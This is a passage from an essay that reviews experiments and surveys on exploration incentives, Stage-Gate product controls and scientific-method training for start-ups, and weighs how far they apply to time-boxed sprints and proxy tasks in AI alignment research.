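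Players did best when their pay depended on their profits in the last ten rounds but not the first ten. Players on a fixed wage could explore without losing pay, but fewer of them found the school. Only 55 per cent kept careful track of their choices and profits, compared with 82 per cent of those paid for the last ten rounds. The most successful terms resemble a time box inside a secure job, with a fixed period in which failure carries no penalty, after which results matter.

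The threat of an early end reduced the share of players who found the school from 80 to 45 per cent. A payment for those whose game ended early seemed to offset part of this drop, but the evidence is weaker. The last column leaves out players whose game ended early, who made up 18 per cent of the group without the payment and 27 per cent of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's choice after ten rounds, the threat still did harm, but the benefit of the payment could have been due to chance.

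Players could also meet the profit limit without exploring, and Ederer and Manso say the harm they predicted depends heavily on this. When people can pass a gate with safe work, the gate encourages them to choose it. If only a striking result would be enough, as may be the case in Nanda's stream, the same threat might make people bolder. The experiment is therefore more relevant to fellowship extensions, which most applicants get, than to a highly competitive sprint.

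The game also differs greatly from research. A session lasted about an hour, players earned $24 on average, and they learned their profits after every round. Ederer and Manso designed the game so that there was something better to find, which no researcher can count on.

Garzón Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience in Drug Development*, found that experience of failure improved later performance only when the failures had come at a late stage, and that experience of success helped more. This suggests that a newcomer may not learn a great deal from a series of ideas she drops after two weeks. One possible reason for the finding is that companies investigate late failures, which are expensive, much more thoroughly than early ones. The post-mortem that Nanda asks for after each sprint may provide some of the same lessons without a late failure.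 His newcomers also get a mentor's view of what went wrong, which drug developers may not have had after an early failure.

### Strict gates and novel products

Many companies develop products with a system called Stage-Gate. Managers divide the work into stages, and at the gate after each one they decide whether the project may continue. This is a corporate form of staged commitment, usually involving far more people and money than a two-week trial.

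Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 projects that had used the Stage-Gate system. Projects were less flexible where managers repeatedly enforced strict, objective criteria. Inflexible projects had more trouble learning, especially when the technology around them was changing fast, and novel products from these projects did worse on the market. Softening the gates by letting projects through on certain conditions did not reduce the harm.

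A team that has to meet the same criteria at every gate has a reason to keep to its original plan, even after learning that a different product would be better. An alignment team could make the same mistake by choosing a proxy task in week two and judging the project by it for the next six months. Language models change quickly, so the task may stop being relevant well before the six months are over. Google DeepMind's advice to replace a task that no longer tracks the real goal guards against this.

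The survey is weak evidence about causes, because managers may be strictest with projects that already worry them. Sethi and Iqbal also compared strict gates with looser ones, so their results don't show whether companies would do better with no gates. Because market performance can be measured only for products that reach the market, the harm they found affects projects that get through the gates. Critics of short cycles worry mainly about good ideas that don't get through.

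Schultz, Salomo and colleagues describe recent results on gates as ambiguous in *How Formal Control Influences Decision‐Making Clarity and Innovation Performance*. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development* reports the answers of 72 engineering managers in the car industry. Their companies had modified their gate process to make it more efficient, without giving up a significant amount of novelty. This suggests that how a company runs its gates matters more than whether it has them, although managers may not be the best judges of how novel their own products are.

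A comparison of four teams in *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (2018) suggests that experienced teams gain from flexibility and inexperienced ones from structure. Two of the teams developed award-winning products, and the other two developed products that failed. One of the successful teams, which had expertise and a flexible process, radically redefined its product halfway through. Four teams are far too few to establish that experience makes this difference, but the finding fits the way Nanda gives newcomers strict limits while Lindsey's group at Anthropic largely works without them.

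Even a leading proponent of Stage-Gate now wants gates to work differently. In an opinion piece, *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) argue that companies still make decisions with systems designed for a slower world, and that they should aim to learn as fast as possible instead of trying to make perfect investments. This aim is close to Perez's advice to reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate.

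### Founders who set their own tests

Randomised trials with start-ups come closest to testing whether clear criteria help people decide when to stop. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year and collected data on them 16 times. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. One group also learned to work out in advance how their idea should perform and to test their hypotheses rigorously. Because both groups received the general training, the trial measured the effect of this scientific approach rather than the effect of training in general.

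According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which supports experiments of this kind, the method made founders less likely to pursue ideas that only looked good or to miss ideas that were better than they looked.

In a larger study under the same main title, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) analysed four randomised trials with 759 firms. Founders who had learned the method abandoned their ideas more often. They also seemed to make a few radical pivots, where other founders made none or kept pivoting, though the evidence for this is less firm. An earlier working-paper version of *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reported simply that the method led to fewer pivots, and that fewer pivots went with better performance.

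The research team offers two explanations for these results. The method may help founders search more efficiently by giving them better information about each idea. It may also make them more doubtful in general, because they realise that what they see could have other explanations. Both would lead founders to stop more often, but they have very different consequences.

A researcher who stops more ideas may complete either more or fewer good projects, as the earlier calculation shows. In that calculation, one idea in five is good, and 80 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of poor ones pass a two-week trial. The researcher stops 68 of every 100 ideas and completes 1.6 good projects a year. If clearer criteria improve the trial, so that 90 per cent of good ideas and only 10 per cent of poor ones pass, she stops 74 ideas and completes 2.0 good projects a year. If she mainly becomes more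 doubtful, so that 60 per cent of good ideas and 17.5 per cent of poor ones pass, she also stops 74 ideas but completes only 1.4 good projects.

A team that starts using strict checkpoints and then drops more projects can't tell from this alone whether its decisions have improved, because it doesn't know how the dropped projects would have turned out. The start-up trials have the same problem, since nobody can observe how an abandoned company would have done. Randomisation helps because researchers can compare the overall performance of the two groups, including both the founders who kept their idea and those who changed it.

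These findings still lack independent confirmation. The only replication of *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* listed in a public replication atlas is the larger study, which shares some authors with the original. The atlas lists no replication of the larger study. Founders in the trials had no fixed two-week limit, so the results support writing down what an idea predicts and testing it, but they are not evidence for a time limit.

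The founders' results seem to conflict with Sethi and Iqbal's finding that enforcing objective criteria caused harm. This may be because the founders chose their own tests and could write new ones when they changed their idea, while product teams had to satisfy managers who kept applying the same standard. If so, a researcher can safely decide in advance what result would count as success in her next experiment, as long as she doesn't also fix what the project must look like in six months. No study has compared the two directly.

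### How far the evidence carries over

| Study | What differed between the groups | Closest counterpart in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Horizon, cost of failing, freedom, feedback and money, all at once | A secure research post compared with a series of short grants |
| Ederer and Manso | Whether early failure cost anything | A time box inside a job compared with a sprint that decides who gets a place |
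| Sethi and Iqbal | How strictly managers enforced the criteria | One fixed proxy task at every checkpoint |
| Camuffo and colleagues | Whether founders learned to set clear tests | Writing down beforehand which result would justify going on |

Azoulay and colleagues agree with Ederer and Manso that people explore more when an early failure doesn't threaten their position. Neither study counts against dropping an idea quickly, since the HHMI scientists and the lemonade sellers could change direction whenever they liked. There is much less evidence about how long a time box should be. Even the NIH scientists' "short" horizon was three years, so nothing here shows whether four weeks would be better than two.

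Experiments on language models are quicker than experiments in biology, and changing direction is easier. A biologist who switches from yeast to mice needs new animals, equipment and skills. It took HHMI scientists four or five years to pull ahead, and part of that delay would be shorter in alignment research, though finding a good question might take just as long. Quick experiments save little time for researchers who work on impossibility proofs or on eliciting latent knowledge, so they may face a delay similar to the biologists'.

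Product development differs from alignment research mainly in who makes the decision. At a company gate, managers judge a project that other people carry out, and a change of plan may affect the factory and the sales department. An alignment team is usually a few people who run the experiments and make the decisions themselves, so they should find it easier to change their plan when they learn something. A fellowship gate is more like a company gate, because participants have to convince a mentor, who makes the decision.

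Start-ups look more like alignment projects, with a few people, an uncertain idea and limited money, but their founders can more easily find criteria that are both clear and relevant. Founders can ask customers whether they would buy the product, and sales eventually show whether the idea was good. Alignment researchers can see whether an idea works on a proxy task, but not whether it achieves their real goal.

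Success would be hard to measure if these studies were repeated in alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues had to treat highly cited papers as breakthroughs, which is reasonable in an established science over ten years or more. In a young field, citations may mostly reflect what is currently popular. Someone who counted citations in 2024, for example, could easily have overrated the early work on sparse autoencoders.
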